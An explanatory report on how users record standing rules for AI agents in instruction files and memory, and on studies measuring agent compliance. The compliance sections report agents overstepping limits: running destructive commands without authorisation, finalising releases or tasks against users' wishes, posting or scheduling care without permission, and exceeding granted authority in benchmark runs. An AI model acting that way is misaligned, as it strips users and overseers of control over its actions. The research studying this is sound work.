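# Instruction files and agent memory as records of users' standing constraints

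## What standing constraints do users record, and how do they reach the model?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages, and chooses each step based on what has happened so far. People who delegate work to agents usually have rules about how it may be done, and many of those rules outlast any single task. A *standing constraint* is a user's rule about how an agent may act, intended to hold across tasks and sessions until the user withdraws it. For example, "Never spend more than £200 without asking me" is a standing constraint, whereas "Use the blue template for this presentation" is an ordinary instruction that lapses when the presentation is finished.

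Users have to write such rules down because a language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. It works only from its *context*, the text it is given when it produces its next action. The *harness*, the program around the model, fills and manages the context, loads files, runs tools and applies checks. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot all supply harnesses for programming. Their users keep standing constraints in instruction files and agent memory. An *instruction file* is a text file, with a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness loads at the start of a session. *Agent memory* is notes that the user or the agent writes in one session and the harness loads or retrieves in a later one.

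### The parts of a rule

A short standing constraint can leave much unsaid. An example from programming is "Never push to main", which assumes knowledge of Git, the program most software teams use to record versions of their files. Git lets a team keep parallel lines of work, called branches, and the branch named "main" usually holds the version everybody relies on. To push is to send changes from one's own machine to the team's shared copy, so a push to main immediately changes the version everybody relies on, possibly before any colleague has reviewed the change. The rule is common enough that Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the manual page for Claude Code's instruction files and memory, includes "Never push directly to main" as a sample line for a company-wide file.

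"Ask before emailing clients" comes from office work and is an *ask-first rule*, which allows an action only after the user approves it. Both rules have the same four parts.

| Part | "Never push to main" | "Ask before emailing clients" |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger (when the rule matters) | The agent has finished some changes and is about to share them | A task leads the agent to write to a client |
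| Action | Pushing to main: forbidden | Sending the email: conditional on approval |
| Scope | Unstated. This project, or every project? | Unstated. Former clients? Calendar invitations? |
| Exceptions | Unstated. An urgent repair at night? | Unstated. A message that the user dictated word for word? |

The *scope of a rule* is the people, places, actions and times to which it applies. In both examples the user wrote four words and left the reader to judge most of the scope and all of the exceptions. An agent could merge its own branch into main through GitHub's website, which changes main without a push from the agent's machine. Whether this breaks the rule depends on why the user wrote it. It does if the user wanted a colleague to review every change, but perhaps not if the user was only worried about accidents at the command line.

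Some written rules spell out more. A sample that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers its customers names a default region for their servers, then states both a scope and an exception: "Do not create resources in other regions unless explicitly asked." OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, the guide to instruction files for Codex, includes a sample rule that requires asking before adding new software dependencies. Another sample in the guide requires notice but not approval: "Never rotate API keys without notifying the security channel." That sample is in the folder for the payments service, so the file's location supplies part of the scope.

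The formats don't prompt users for the missing parts. AGENTS.md, an open format used by more than 60,000 open-source projects, is plain text with headings and no required fields. A user can write a trigger, a scope and a list of exceptions, but only in prose, and the model has to extract them.

### From a file on disk to text in the context

Claude Code's behaviour as of June 2026 shows fairly fully how a rule reaches the model. Suppose a consultant keeps the rule "ask before emailing clients" in a personal file in her home folder, her team keeps "never push to main" in the top-level folder of a project called `shop`, and she starts Claude Code in the subfolder `shop/checkout`.

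The harness first checks for a company-wide file and her personal file, then walks up the folder tree from `shop/checkout`, looking in each folder for a CLAUDE.md and a private companion file, CLAUDE.local.md. Any of these files can import others, which can import more, to a depth of four. The harness then joins everything it finds into one text, with the broadest instructions first and those nearest to the working folder last. No file replaces another at this stage, so if two conflict, both versions go in.

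The harness then adds the joined text to the context. According to Anthropic, the text arrives as a user message after the system prompt (the vendor's opening instructions to the model). A rule such as "never push to main" is then a few words among many thousands. The loading process doesn't check later commands, such as `git push origin main`, against the rule, so the rule has an effect only if the model follows it.

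Codex works similarly. As of May 2026, it read one global file, then at most one file from each folder between the project's top folder and the working folder, and joined them with blank lines. It stopped adding files once the total reached 32 KiB, a limit that users can raise. Because the broadest files go in first, rules in the folder closest to the work are the first to be left out. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md files in full, although Anthropic advises keeping each one under 200 lines because the model follows long files less well.

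According to its *Rules* documentation as of August 2026, Cursor distinguished project rules, user rules, team rules and AGENTS.md files, and placed the text of whichever rules applied at the start of the model's context. The four products therefore differ mainly in their folders and limits, since they all give the model stored rules as ordinary text.

A rule can also fail before this point, because the products do not all read the same files. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced support for AGENTS.md and lists CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md among the other filenames the agent recognises. Cursor also reads CLAUDE.md. As of June 2026, Claude Code read CLAUDE.md but not AGENTS.md, unless the user created a CLAUDE.md that imported it or linked the two. If a team records "never push to main" only in AGENTS.md, the rule may never reach the agent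 of a new member who uses Claude Code. Claude Code's `/memory` command shows which files a session has loaded, so it is the obvious first check when an agent seems to ignore a rule.

### Rules that load on demand

An always-loaded file takes up context space in every session, including the many sessions where most of its rules are irrelevant. Vendors therefore also let users store rules that load only when they seem relevant. In Claude Code, a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder of the working folder loads only when the agent reads a file in that subfolder. Users can also attach a file pattern to a rule, such as all TypeScript files under `src/api`, so that the rule loads when the agent reads a matching file. Skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task, load when the user calls for them or when the model judges them relevant.

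This arrangement suits code conventions, which apply to particular files, but it doesn't suit the two running examples, because an agent can push to main or send an email without first opening any particular file. Anthropic states that rules with a file pattern load when the agent reads a matching file, "not on every tool use". A constraint on an action therefore belongs in a file that the harness always loads, and a user who tidies a long CLAUDE.md by moving everything into pattern-based rules may switch off the constraints that matter most. Placement also matters after *compaction*, in which the harness replaces older parts of the context with a summary when space runs short. Claude Code then reloads the project's main file from disk, but it does not automatically reload the files from subfolders.

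### Saved memories and notes that the agent writes

Many people never write an instruction file. They tell the agent a rule in conversation and expect it to remember. What happens to that rule depends on the product and has changed several times.

ChatGPT is the example with the most users outside programming. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, describes how it developed. Saved memories, introduced in April 2024, were a list of separate items that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that". From April 2025, a background process also drew on past chats. The new version, which the technology news site Thurrott dates to 4 June 2026, continually rewrites a broader picture of the user from many conversations. OpenAI says it made the change because the old lists went out of date. Any stored constraint can likewise become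 a *stale rule*, meaning that it no longer matches the user's wishes or the facts it assumes.

The change makes ChatGPT's memory less suitable for standing constraints. Users could read, edit and delete the wording of a saved memory. The new system shows a memory summary, and OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, warns that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still draw on. Users can correct the summary, delete items from it and, where the option is available, return to the older list. But ChatGPT looks up remembered context only when that seems likely to improve a response, and what it has derived from past chats can change as the system reassesses what is useful. In the thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* on OpenAI's community forum, one user objected that the old list had served as "a lightweight configuration layer", not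 as casual personalisation, which is a fair description of what a standing constraint needs. ChatGPT's custom instructions, a separate field for direct guidance on how it should respond, are closer to an instruction file, and "ask before emailing clients" is safer there than in a remembered chat.

OpenAI names following "preferences and constraints" as one of its three aims for memory. Its examples are a vegetarian who wants suitable recipes and a user who does not want to hear about someone called Stan. These constraints apply to what ChatGPT says, so they show little about whether a remembered rule would restrain an agent that is about to act on someone's behalf.

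Coding agents also write their own notes. With Claude Code's auto memory, on by default as of June 2026, the model selects build commands, debugging insights and preferences to save. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever limit comes first, and the model opens more detailed notes as needed. If a user asks Claude to remember "always use pnpm, not npm", the rule goes into these notes by default and is added to CLAUDE.md only if the user requests it. The notes apply to one repository on one machine, so a developer's instruction to "remember, never push to main" won't reach a colleague's agent or the developer's own agent in another project.

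The equivalent feature in Codex was off by default as of May 2026. Codex generates its notes in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while, and it skips short sessions, so a rule that someone mentions in a quick exchange may never become a note. OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md or project documents, and to treat memories as a helpful aid but never as the only source of rules that must always apply.

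### What the files contain

Several research groups have read large numbers of instruction files from public software projects. The largest collection is in *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gathered 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories (project folders with their histories) and sorted the contents of a sample of 332 files by hand into 16 categories. Of the sampled files, 75.9% had instructions about testing, 68.1% described the software's architecture, and 63.0% explained how to build and run it. Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 253 CLAUDE.md files by an overlapping team, found security in 8.7%, but the two samples differ too much to show a trend.

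The security category, which appeared in 14.8% of the files, covers vulnerabilities and safe practice in the software, so that figure is not the share of files with a standing constraint. A rule against pushing to main would more naturally fall under "development process", which appeared in 65.1% of the files. That category covers guidelines for version control, but it also includes many descriptions of how a team works. None of the categories isolates rules about what the agent itself may do.

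Jiang and Nam (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, come closer. They studied the Cursor rules of 401 repositories, coding 30 by hand and using a language model to label every line of the rest. Half of the repositories contained a directive aimed specifically at a language model, rather than information that would help any programmer. In 36%, at least one line covered the agent's behaviour, such as when to ask a question or what to avoid, but such lines made up only 2% of the text. One of their examples, "Do not run test-teardown even if tests are successful", is a standing constraint in the full sense, and it goes on to say that the user will do that manually or ask for it. Jiang and Nam found security guidance in 34% of repositories, more than twice the figure in *Agent READMEs*. Much of the gap may come from how repositories were counted, since those in their data had 4.7 rule files on average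 and a single line was enough to count.

So constraints on conduct make up a small part of files that mostly describe a project. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It splits the rule files of 83 projects into 7,310 separate rules and classifies 5.7% of them under the behaviour and decisions of the AI, 2.2% under version control and 1.1% under the use of tools. The projects were mostly small, and about half had a single contributor.

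Cai and colleagues also asked why people change their rules, and the answers relate more closely to standing constraints. Of the 99 practitioners surveyed, 77.8% said they modify rule files to correct the AI's errors. A *correction* is a user's statement or edit showing that the agent acted wrongly and should act differently, and many rules seem to start as corrections. Anthropic encourages this by recommending that users add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time.

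The paper's abstract adds that developers typically make such corrections by adding new prohibitions. This claim rests on the projects' histories, not on the survey. Among 504 changes with an identifiable reason, the researchers classed 32 as corrections, of which 22 added a new rule and the rest edited or deleted an old one. But introducing a prohibition was one of their criteria for classing a change as a correction, so the link between the two partly results from the classification. Corrections also appear much less common in the histories (6.3% of the explained changes) than in the survey (77.8% of respondents). Perhaps people remember the irritating occasions best, or seldom record in a project's history that the agent got something wrong.

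About 72% of the survey's respondents said they have an AI generate rules and then refine them. A line in an instruction file may therefore be a considered wish or boilerplate that the user skimmed and left in. The model cannot reliably distinguish the two, because the text looks the same in both cases.

All of these numbers come from public code repositories. There is no comparable count of the rules people give agents for email, purchases or calendars, where the rules sit in private accounts. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) does describe one case in detail, a personal repository of job applications, language study and administrative deadlines that three agent tools edited daily under a shared AGENTS.md. The file's central ask-first rule let the agents add log entries freely but required the owner's explicit approval for any change to the rules. The instruction-file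 approach carried over to office work without difficulty, though the owner was evidently a skilled programmer.

### Informing the model and limiting the action

The methods described so far give the model text, but a harness can also enforce a rule directly. A *permission* is a setting that determines which actions the harness will carry out, refuse or put to the user for approval. A *hook* is code that the harness runs before or after an action and that can block it. According to Anthropic, Claude treats CLAUDE.md and its own notes as context and is not guaranteed to follow them strictly, whereas the harness enforces permission settings whatever the model outputs. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, likewise describes the file as guidance, not enforcement. In OpenAI's Codex glossary, AGENTS.md is a guidance file, and a separate "approval policy" sets out when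 Codex must ask before acting.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's system contained both kinds. The agents read AGENTS.md and a set of task instructions, and could in principle disregard either. A hook inspected every shell command and blocked destructive ones, and a further check examined each batch of changes before git accepted it. Another hook mixed the two kinds. Code triggered it reliably after certain edits, but it only printed a reminder, so its effect depended on the model.

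The running examples differ in how easily code can enforce them. A hook can check whether a git command targets main and block it if so. For email, OpenAI's documentation says that by March 2026 Codex could request approval before calls to connected apps that advertise side effects, which would include sending a message. That check would not distinguish clients from other recipients, so the user would have to approve every email, supply a list of client addresses, or rely on the model to interpret that part of the rule. When a rule depends entirely on the model's interpretation, the useful measure is the *compliance rate*, the share of occasions the rule applied to on which the agent followed it.

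## How often do agents follow the rules in an instruction file?

Coding agents follow the average checkable rule about 60% of the time it applies, but hardly any rule has a compliance rate near 60%. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, found this by comparing the instruction files of real software projects with the changes agents later made to those projects. Most of the rules they could check concern code, such as how to name a file. Rules about what an agent may do are rarer in their data, so the evidence on those comes mainly from other studies.

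### From written rules to checking scripts

Voria and colleagues combined the instruction files studied in *Agent READMEs* with a large collection of agents' commits, which are saved batches of changes to a project. They kept a commit only if strong evidence, such as a bot account, tied it to GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or OpenAI Codex. Because teams edit their instruction files, the researchers matched each commit to the version of the file in force at the time. This gave them 621 file versions and 6,541 commits from 268 repositories.

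A language model then extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the snapshots and judged each one against three criteria. The file had to state the instruction directly, the instruction had to describe something concrete that an agent could do, and the project's files had to show afterwards whether the agent had done it. "Run the linter" fails the third criterion because running a linter, a program that checks code for style and simple errors, can leave the files unchanged.

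For each remaining rule, another model wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the rule and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and at least one other script largely agreed with it. They ran the accepted scripts only on commits that touched a relevant type of file, since a rule about Python names has no bearing on a change to a settings file. (ContextCov, another research system, derives similar checks from instruction files in order to enforce the rules.)

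| Stage | Rules remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidate instructions | 14,902 |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 |
| Also concrete enough to act on | 8,726 |
| Also visible in the project's files | 6,552 |
| Researchers accepted a checking script | 4,123 |
| At least one relevant commit existed | 2,053 |

The results therefore describe 13.8% of the candidates, and some kinds of rules were lost more often than others. Instructions about building and running the software made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete rules but only 2.9% of those that left a visible trace. Ask-first rules are even harder to check, because a commit looks the same whether or not the agent asked for approval. The scripts received the branch name, though, so they could at least partly check a rule about the main branch.

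### An average that fits few rules

For each of the 2,053 rules, Voria and colleagues calculated the share of relevant commits that complied. The mean share was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit, 8.3% in some, and 37.3% in none.

An average compliance rate can hide large differences between rules. Suppose a file has five rules that each apply to the same ten commits, and the agent always follows three of them and never follows the other two. It has complied on 30 of 50 occasions, or 60%. A user who knew only the average might expect every rule to fail four times in ten and repeat all five in each request. That would waste effort on the three rules that already work, while the other two may need rewording or enforcement by code. Spot checks mislead for the same reason, since an agent that follows one rule may ignore others.

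Small samples explain part, but not most, of the split between rules that were always followed and rules that were never followed. The median rule had only three relevant commits, and 540 rules had exactly one, which meant their rates could only be 0% or 100%. But if each rule had an independent 60% chance of being followed at each commit, about 91% of rules with five commits would have both compliance and breaches (1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.91). Among the 819 rules with five or more relevant commits, only 13.8% did.

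Faulty scripts are a more serious worry. One of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts and judged that 67 (71.3%) implemented the rule correctly. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement, such as by requiring a filename that the instruction file gave only as an illustration. A script like that would fail almost every commit. Other scripts were too permissive. Of those accepted, 62.3% returned a pass when a commit contained nothing relevant to check. Filtering by file type removes many of these cases, but not commits that change the right type of file for an unrelated reason. Both faults tend to produce the same verdict repeatedly, so they would add rules to both the "always" and "never" groups.

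Voria and colleagues call their non-compliance figure a lower bound because some of their scripts were too permissive. They also acknowledge that over-strict scripts inflate the figure and that they cannot calculate the net effect, so it seems safer not to treat it as a lower bound. The split is probably real, but the true shares could differ noticeably from 54% and 37%.

There is also no comparison with agents that never saw the rule. An agent may name its files correctly out of habit, because most programmers name theirs that way, in which case even a 100% rate would not show that it was following the instruction file.

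Compliance differed by subject, averaging 63.6% for rules about implementation, 60.2% for documentation and 49.2% for testing. Rules about the development process, which would include "never push to main", averaged 34.0%, with a median of zero. The development process figures are based on only 50 rules, of which 14 had three or more relevant commits. Among rules with at least three relevant commits, the gap between this category and the others was no longer statistically significant.

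Copilot's commits complied with 66.0% of rules on average, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code held among rules with more evidence, but its lead over Codex did not. Neither comparison adjusts for differences in the rules each product's users write, so the figures do not show that Copilot is better at following rules. The collection of instruction files dates from 2025, and many of the commits probably come from models that vendors have since replaced.

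### One rule added to many files

An experiment can distinguish following a rule from habit by using a rule that no agent would follow by accident. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, took such a rule from McMillan's factorial study of how instruction files are structured. It required the agent to write the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. The researchers put the rule at the end of the real instruction files for 86 programming tasks, tried four wordings, and ran each combination three times.

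Claude Opus 5's compliance rate in Claude Code ranged from 64.2% to 78.0%, depending on the wording. Claude Sonnet 5's ranged from 17.3% to 71.6% in the same harness. Two models with downloadable weights did far worse in a different harness, qwen-code. The rate never exceeded 20.4% for gpt-oss-120b and stayed below 1.5% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The experiment cannot show whether the models or the harness caused those low rates, because neither model was tested in another harness.

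So even the best combination broke a short, clear and harmless rule in more than a fifth of sessions. However, Tsuchida and colleagues counted a session as compliant only if every affected function carried the comment, so an agent that marked nine functions out of ten failed. They cite an earlier benchmark, OctoBench, in which compliance with individual policies was between 79.75% and 85.64%. These rates are hard to compare across studies because one study may count each rule separately and another whole sessions.

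### Noticing a rule and obeying it

An agent can break a rule because the rule never entered its context, or because the rule was in its context and the agent acted against it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tried to separate these two causes. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, contains 106 programming issues from 49 open-source projects that have rules about contributions made with AI. Some projects ban these contributions, while others require contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks, or leave a particular step to a human.

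Many of these rules sit in files such as CONTRIBUTING.md, a guide for outside contributors that a harness does not normally load. When the harness had not already loaded the relevant rule, the four agents tested opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 cases. In unaided runs, 242 of 248 violations happened without the agent opening the file.

Yang and colleagues then copied the exact rule into AGENTS.md, which every harness in the test supplied to its model. Separately, for runs in which the agent had broken a rule unaided, they sent it one message naming the rule and asking it to fix the problem. The ranges below cover the four agents.

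| What the rule requires | Compliance unaided | Compliance with the rule in AGENTS.md | Violations repaired after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not estimated | 0–33% |

Agents often failed to disclose because they had not noticed the disclosure rule. Three of the four disclosed far more often once it was in AGENTS.md. In some of the remaining failures, agents named the wrong vendor, for instance by signing work from another company's model as Claude's.

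GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs whether or not the rule was in AGENTS.md, and GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever ran them in either case. This behavior is better described as habit than as compliance. According to the paper's abstract, reminders and quoted rules improve verification, but the paper's results do not support this. Only the message after the violation made a clear difference.

The bans show that noticing a rule is sometimes not enough to make an agent follow it. With the ban in AGENTS.md, three agents never refused and GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs. But the ban came from the project, while the user had asked for a fix. An agent that continued put its user's request ahead of a third party's rule, so these results do not show that it would ignore a ban set by the user.

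Rules that reserve a step for a human are closer to "ask before emailing clients", the kind of rule that many users would most like to rely on. No agent complied unaided in any of 37 valid runs, and the message led to a correction in only three of them. With nine or ten runs per agent, any one agent's true rate of unaided compliance could still be as high as about a third.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested a much wider range of rules. They turned the documentation of 12 projects into 823 rules that code could check, then ran four models in two harnesses on 500 programming tasks. When the researchers told agents where to find the documents and asked them to look, the agents still broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. They tried to fetch a relevant document in 28.9% of runs and obtained text from such a document in 12.6% of runs.

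In a second version of the test, Dang and colleagues put all of a project's rules in one local file and told the agent to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and average compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points, to 64.4% in one harness and 67.0% in the other. Most of the shortfall from full compliance therefore remained, even though agents usually opened the file.

The gains varied widely by type of rule. Compliance rose from about 60% to about 90% for rules on Git and commits, but stayed at or below 31% for rules on AI-assisted contributions. It barely changed from about 84% for rules on programming style, presumably because models already write in the expected style.

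The result for Git rules is encouraging compared with the 34.0% that Voria and colleagues report for development-process rules, and suggests that such rules are not inherently hard to follow. But the examples of Git rules mostly concern form, such as keeping the first line of a commit message under 72 characters, and an agent can follow a rule like that without compromising its task. "Never push to main" may keep an agent from finishing its task, so the 90% rate should not be assumed to apply to it.

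Dang and colleagues recorded each agent's steps as well as its final files. In the runs where the agent solved the programming task, 50.3% of violations occurred during the work, such as failing to run the tests before committing. Inspecting only commits would miss these violations.

### Whether the files help with the task

Whether an instruction file makes an agent better at its job is a separate question from whether the agent follows it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared four coding agents with and without instruction files. The comparison used 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files and 300 tasks from better-known projects that had none.

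Compared with having no file, files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, and files generated by a model lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks, but neither difference was significant. Agents with a file did more work, including more searching and testing, and generated files increased the cost by 20% to 23%.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions well, mainly because agents used the tools that the files named. Agents used uv, a program for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. The difference shows that the file changed what agents did, but it isn't a compliance rate, because it doesn't count the times an agent should have used uv and didn't. Naming a tool also helps an agent finish its task, whereas a standing constraint often makes the task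 harder. Agents could therefore use named tools well and still never follow many other rules.

Following a rules file can lower an agent's task score. In a small trial reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave newer versions of four agents a one-page rules file and scored their work with hidden tests. Three agents' scores barely changed, but Codex's fell sharply. One rule in the file conflicted with the tasks, and Codex followed the rule while the other agents followed the task. The tests scored work against the task, so Codex looked the least capable because it followed the rule.

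### What users complain about

Benchmarks use prepared tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often broken rules cause problems for people in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched the conversations for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass removed unsupported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of them, making this the most common kind of problem.

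The figure is a share of visible problems, not a violation rate. Nobody counted the times a constraint applied and the agent followed it, so agents could be obeying almost always or only rarely. The constraints also include instructions that a developer gave earlier in the same conversation, so many were not standing constraints.

Tang and colleagues found that constraint violations made up a growing share of problems over time, while problems became less frequent per user message. The growing share therefore does not show that violations became more common. To take invented numbers, if problems fell from 100 to 50 a month and the share rose from 30% to 40%, violations would still have fallen from 30 to 20. The trend does suggest that agents improved faster at writing correct code than at respecting limits.

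The individual cases resemble everyday standing constraints more closely than most benchmark rules do. Some agents marked tasks as finished although the developer had reserved that decision, and did so again after repeated objections. Others ran destructive commands without authorisation. Violations made up 49.49% of problems in command-line sessions, compared with 32.26% in code editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that people delegate broader tasks at the command line, although the two groups also used different agents.

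Most problems of all kinds only created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, but most of those involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. In 91.49% of the cases where the conversation showed a problem being resolved, the agent had needed the developer's objection. The data doesn't include cases where developers silently repaired the damage themselves.

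### Staying within a grant of authority

Outside programming, the nearest measurement is of whether agents do more than their users authorised. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks across ten domains, including office work, e-commerce, travel and healthcare. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it read a forum, but has not authorised it to post from the user's account.

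The researchers ran four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort, and agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

The limit in these tasks comes from the user's request, so the study tests whether agents stay within what the user authorised, not whether they recall a stored rule. Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. They built every task around a known way of overstepping and included something to encourage it, while much ordinary work includes no such encouragement. However, they scored only the forbidden actions they had specified in advance, so their scoring would miss any others.

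The study's internal comparisons are more informative than its headline rate. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted a malicious instruction. They overstepped about as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The second comparison matters for a rule like "ask before emailing clients", which a user may want the agent to obey even when the email itself would be fine.

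Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. But the agents chose when to ask, so requiring them to ask might not bring the same improvement.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange care for patients, comes closer to testing a written ask-first rule. The agents had a playbook listing when they must get consent, and they read it in 76% of runs, but some still scheduled care without the patient's permission. In seven hard scenarios, agents achieved every required outcome in 52 runs, but none of those runs earned a full pass. Each scenario had one permission requirement that almost every agent missed, similar to the coding rules that agents never follow.

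Agents broke permission rules somewhat less often when they had read the consent rule. Averaged over nine models, they broke a permission rule in 29% of the runs in which they had read the playbook and in 39% of the runs in which they had not.

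## Why does an agent break a rule that it can still see?

An agent can break a rule that stays in its context from the first action to the last. This differs from losing the rule when a summary replaces older text, and reloading the file will not necessarily fix it. In the most thorough experiment so far, the task and the amount of code the agent had already written mattered more than the causes people usually suspect. Long files, rules placed in the middle of a file, and contradictions between files had no detectable effect.

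### Changing the file around one rule

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two web projects. The sessions produced 16,050 new or changed functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). The instruction file required an "@tracked" comment at the start of every new or changed function and explained that an internal audit system needed it. Tsuchida and colleagues later borrowed this rule. In sessions without an instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment.

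McMillan then varied four features of the instruction files. The figures below come from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the smaller project.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; plus AGENTS.md; plus two more files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
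| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent; present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

The contradicting rule told the agent to put no comments inside functions except documentation. Agents added the marker just as often with that rule present as without it.

None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, which can mean that a feature has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To distinguish the two, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. "No effect" predicted the data better than "some effect" by a factor of about 10 for file length and about 19 for the contradicting rule. The advantage shrank to roughly five to one under the least favourable starting assumptions. These two results are positive evidence that the effect is absent or very small, at least within the range tested.

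McMillan reports no such support for the position of the rule or the number of files. The experiment rules out differences of more than about 6 percentage points for either, but not smaller ones. A rule on line 2 did 5.9 points better than a rule on the last line, so rules near the top of the file may still have a small advantage.

### Compliance within a session

The odds of compliance were about 5.6% lower for each additional function an agent wrote in a session (odds ratio 0.944). Odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of a breach, so a 90% compliance rate means odds of 9 to 1. Ten functions later, the odds would be 9 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 5.1 to 1, a compliance rate of 83%.

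The real curve was less smooth than this. In about two-thirds of the sessions with an instruction file, agents omitted the comment at least once, typically first at the fourth function. After the first omission, they still added the comment to 55.0% of functions. They seem to have followed the rule intermittently from early on, rather than gradually forgetting it or abandoning it.

The trend also depended on the task. When agents added a login system, compliance dipped but recovered, with no overall decline. When they built an analytics dashboard, each additional function multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.831, which over ten functions would take a 90% compliance rate down to 59%. McMillan had not planned to test for the decline and noticed it while analysing the data, so it needs replication. The decline also appeared on the second project and with Claude Opus 4.6.

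The task made a larger difference than anything in the files. Agents marked 71.3% of functions when building the dashboard but only 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. Only the sidebar task mainly required changes to existing code. There, an agent sees many functions without the comment and may copy that pattern, but comparing two tasks is not enough to establish this.

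Failing to notice the rule does not fully explain the omissions. In 9.7% of sessions the agent explicitly mentioned the rule, and 28% of the functions in those sessions still lacked the comment.

### Longer files and more rules

Other research finds that compliance falls as the number of instructions grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules at once, such as words to include, words to avoid and an exact closing sentence. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied all of them in 93.8% of essays. The figure fell to 75.0% with 20 rules, 23.8% with 40 and zero with 80. None of the other models exceeded 2% with 80 rules.

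This decline is partly due to a longer list giving the model more chances to slip. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule independently and equally well, its score with 10 rules would imply a compliance rate of 99.4% per rule. At that rate, about 60% of essays with 80 rules would have followed every rule. None did, so either the model followed individual rules less well or the rules interfered with each other, as could happen when a short essay has to fit dozens of required words.

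Models also tend to follow each rule less often when they are given more rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this research and describes IFScale, a benchmark that asks models to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. At 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 obeyed a limit on the length of code lines 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only style rule, but 20% and 2% of the time when five others were added. Both models are old, and the drop is steep enough to suggest that some of the added rules encouraged longer lines.

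These results are compatible with McMillan's, because a longer file does not necessarily apply more rules to each action. Eliav's rules all applied to the same short essay. McMillan lengthened the file with project information typical of real instruction files, little of which competes with adding a comment. McMillan's experiment did not vary how many rules applied to the same function, so it does not show that an agent could follow 500 lines of active rules as well as it follows 25.

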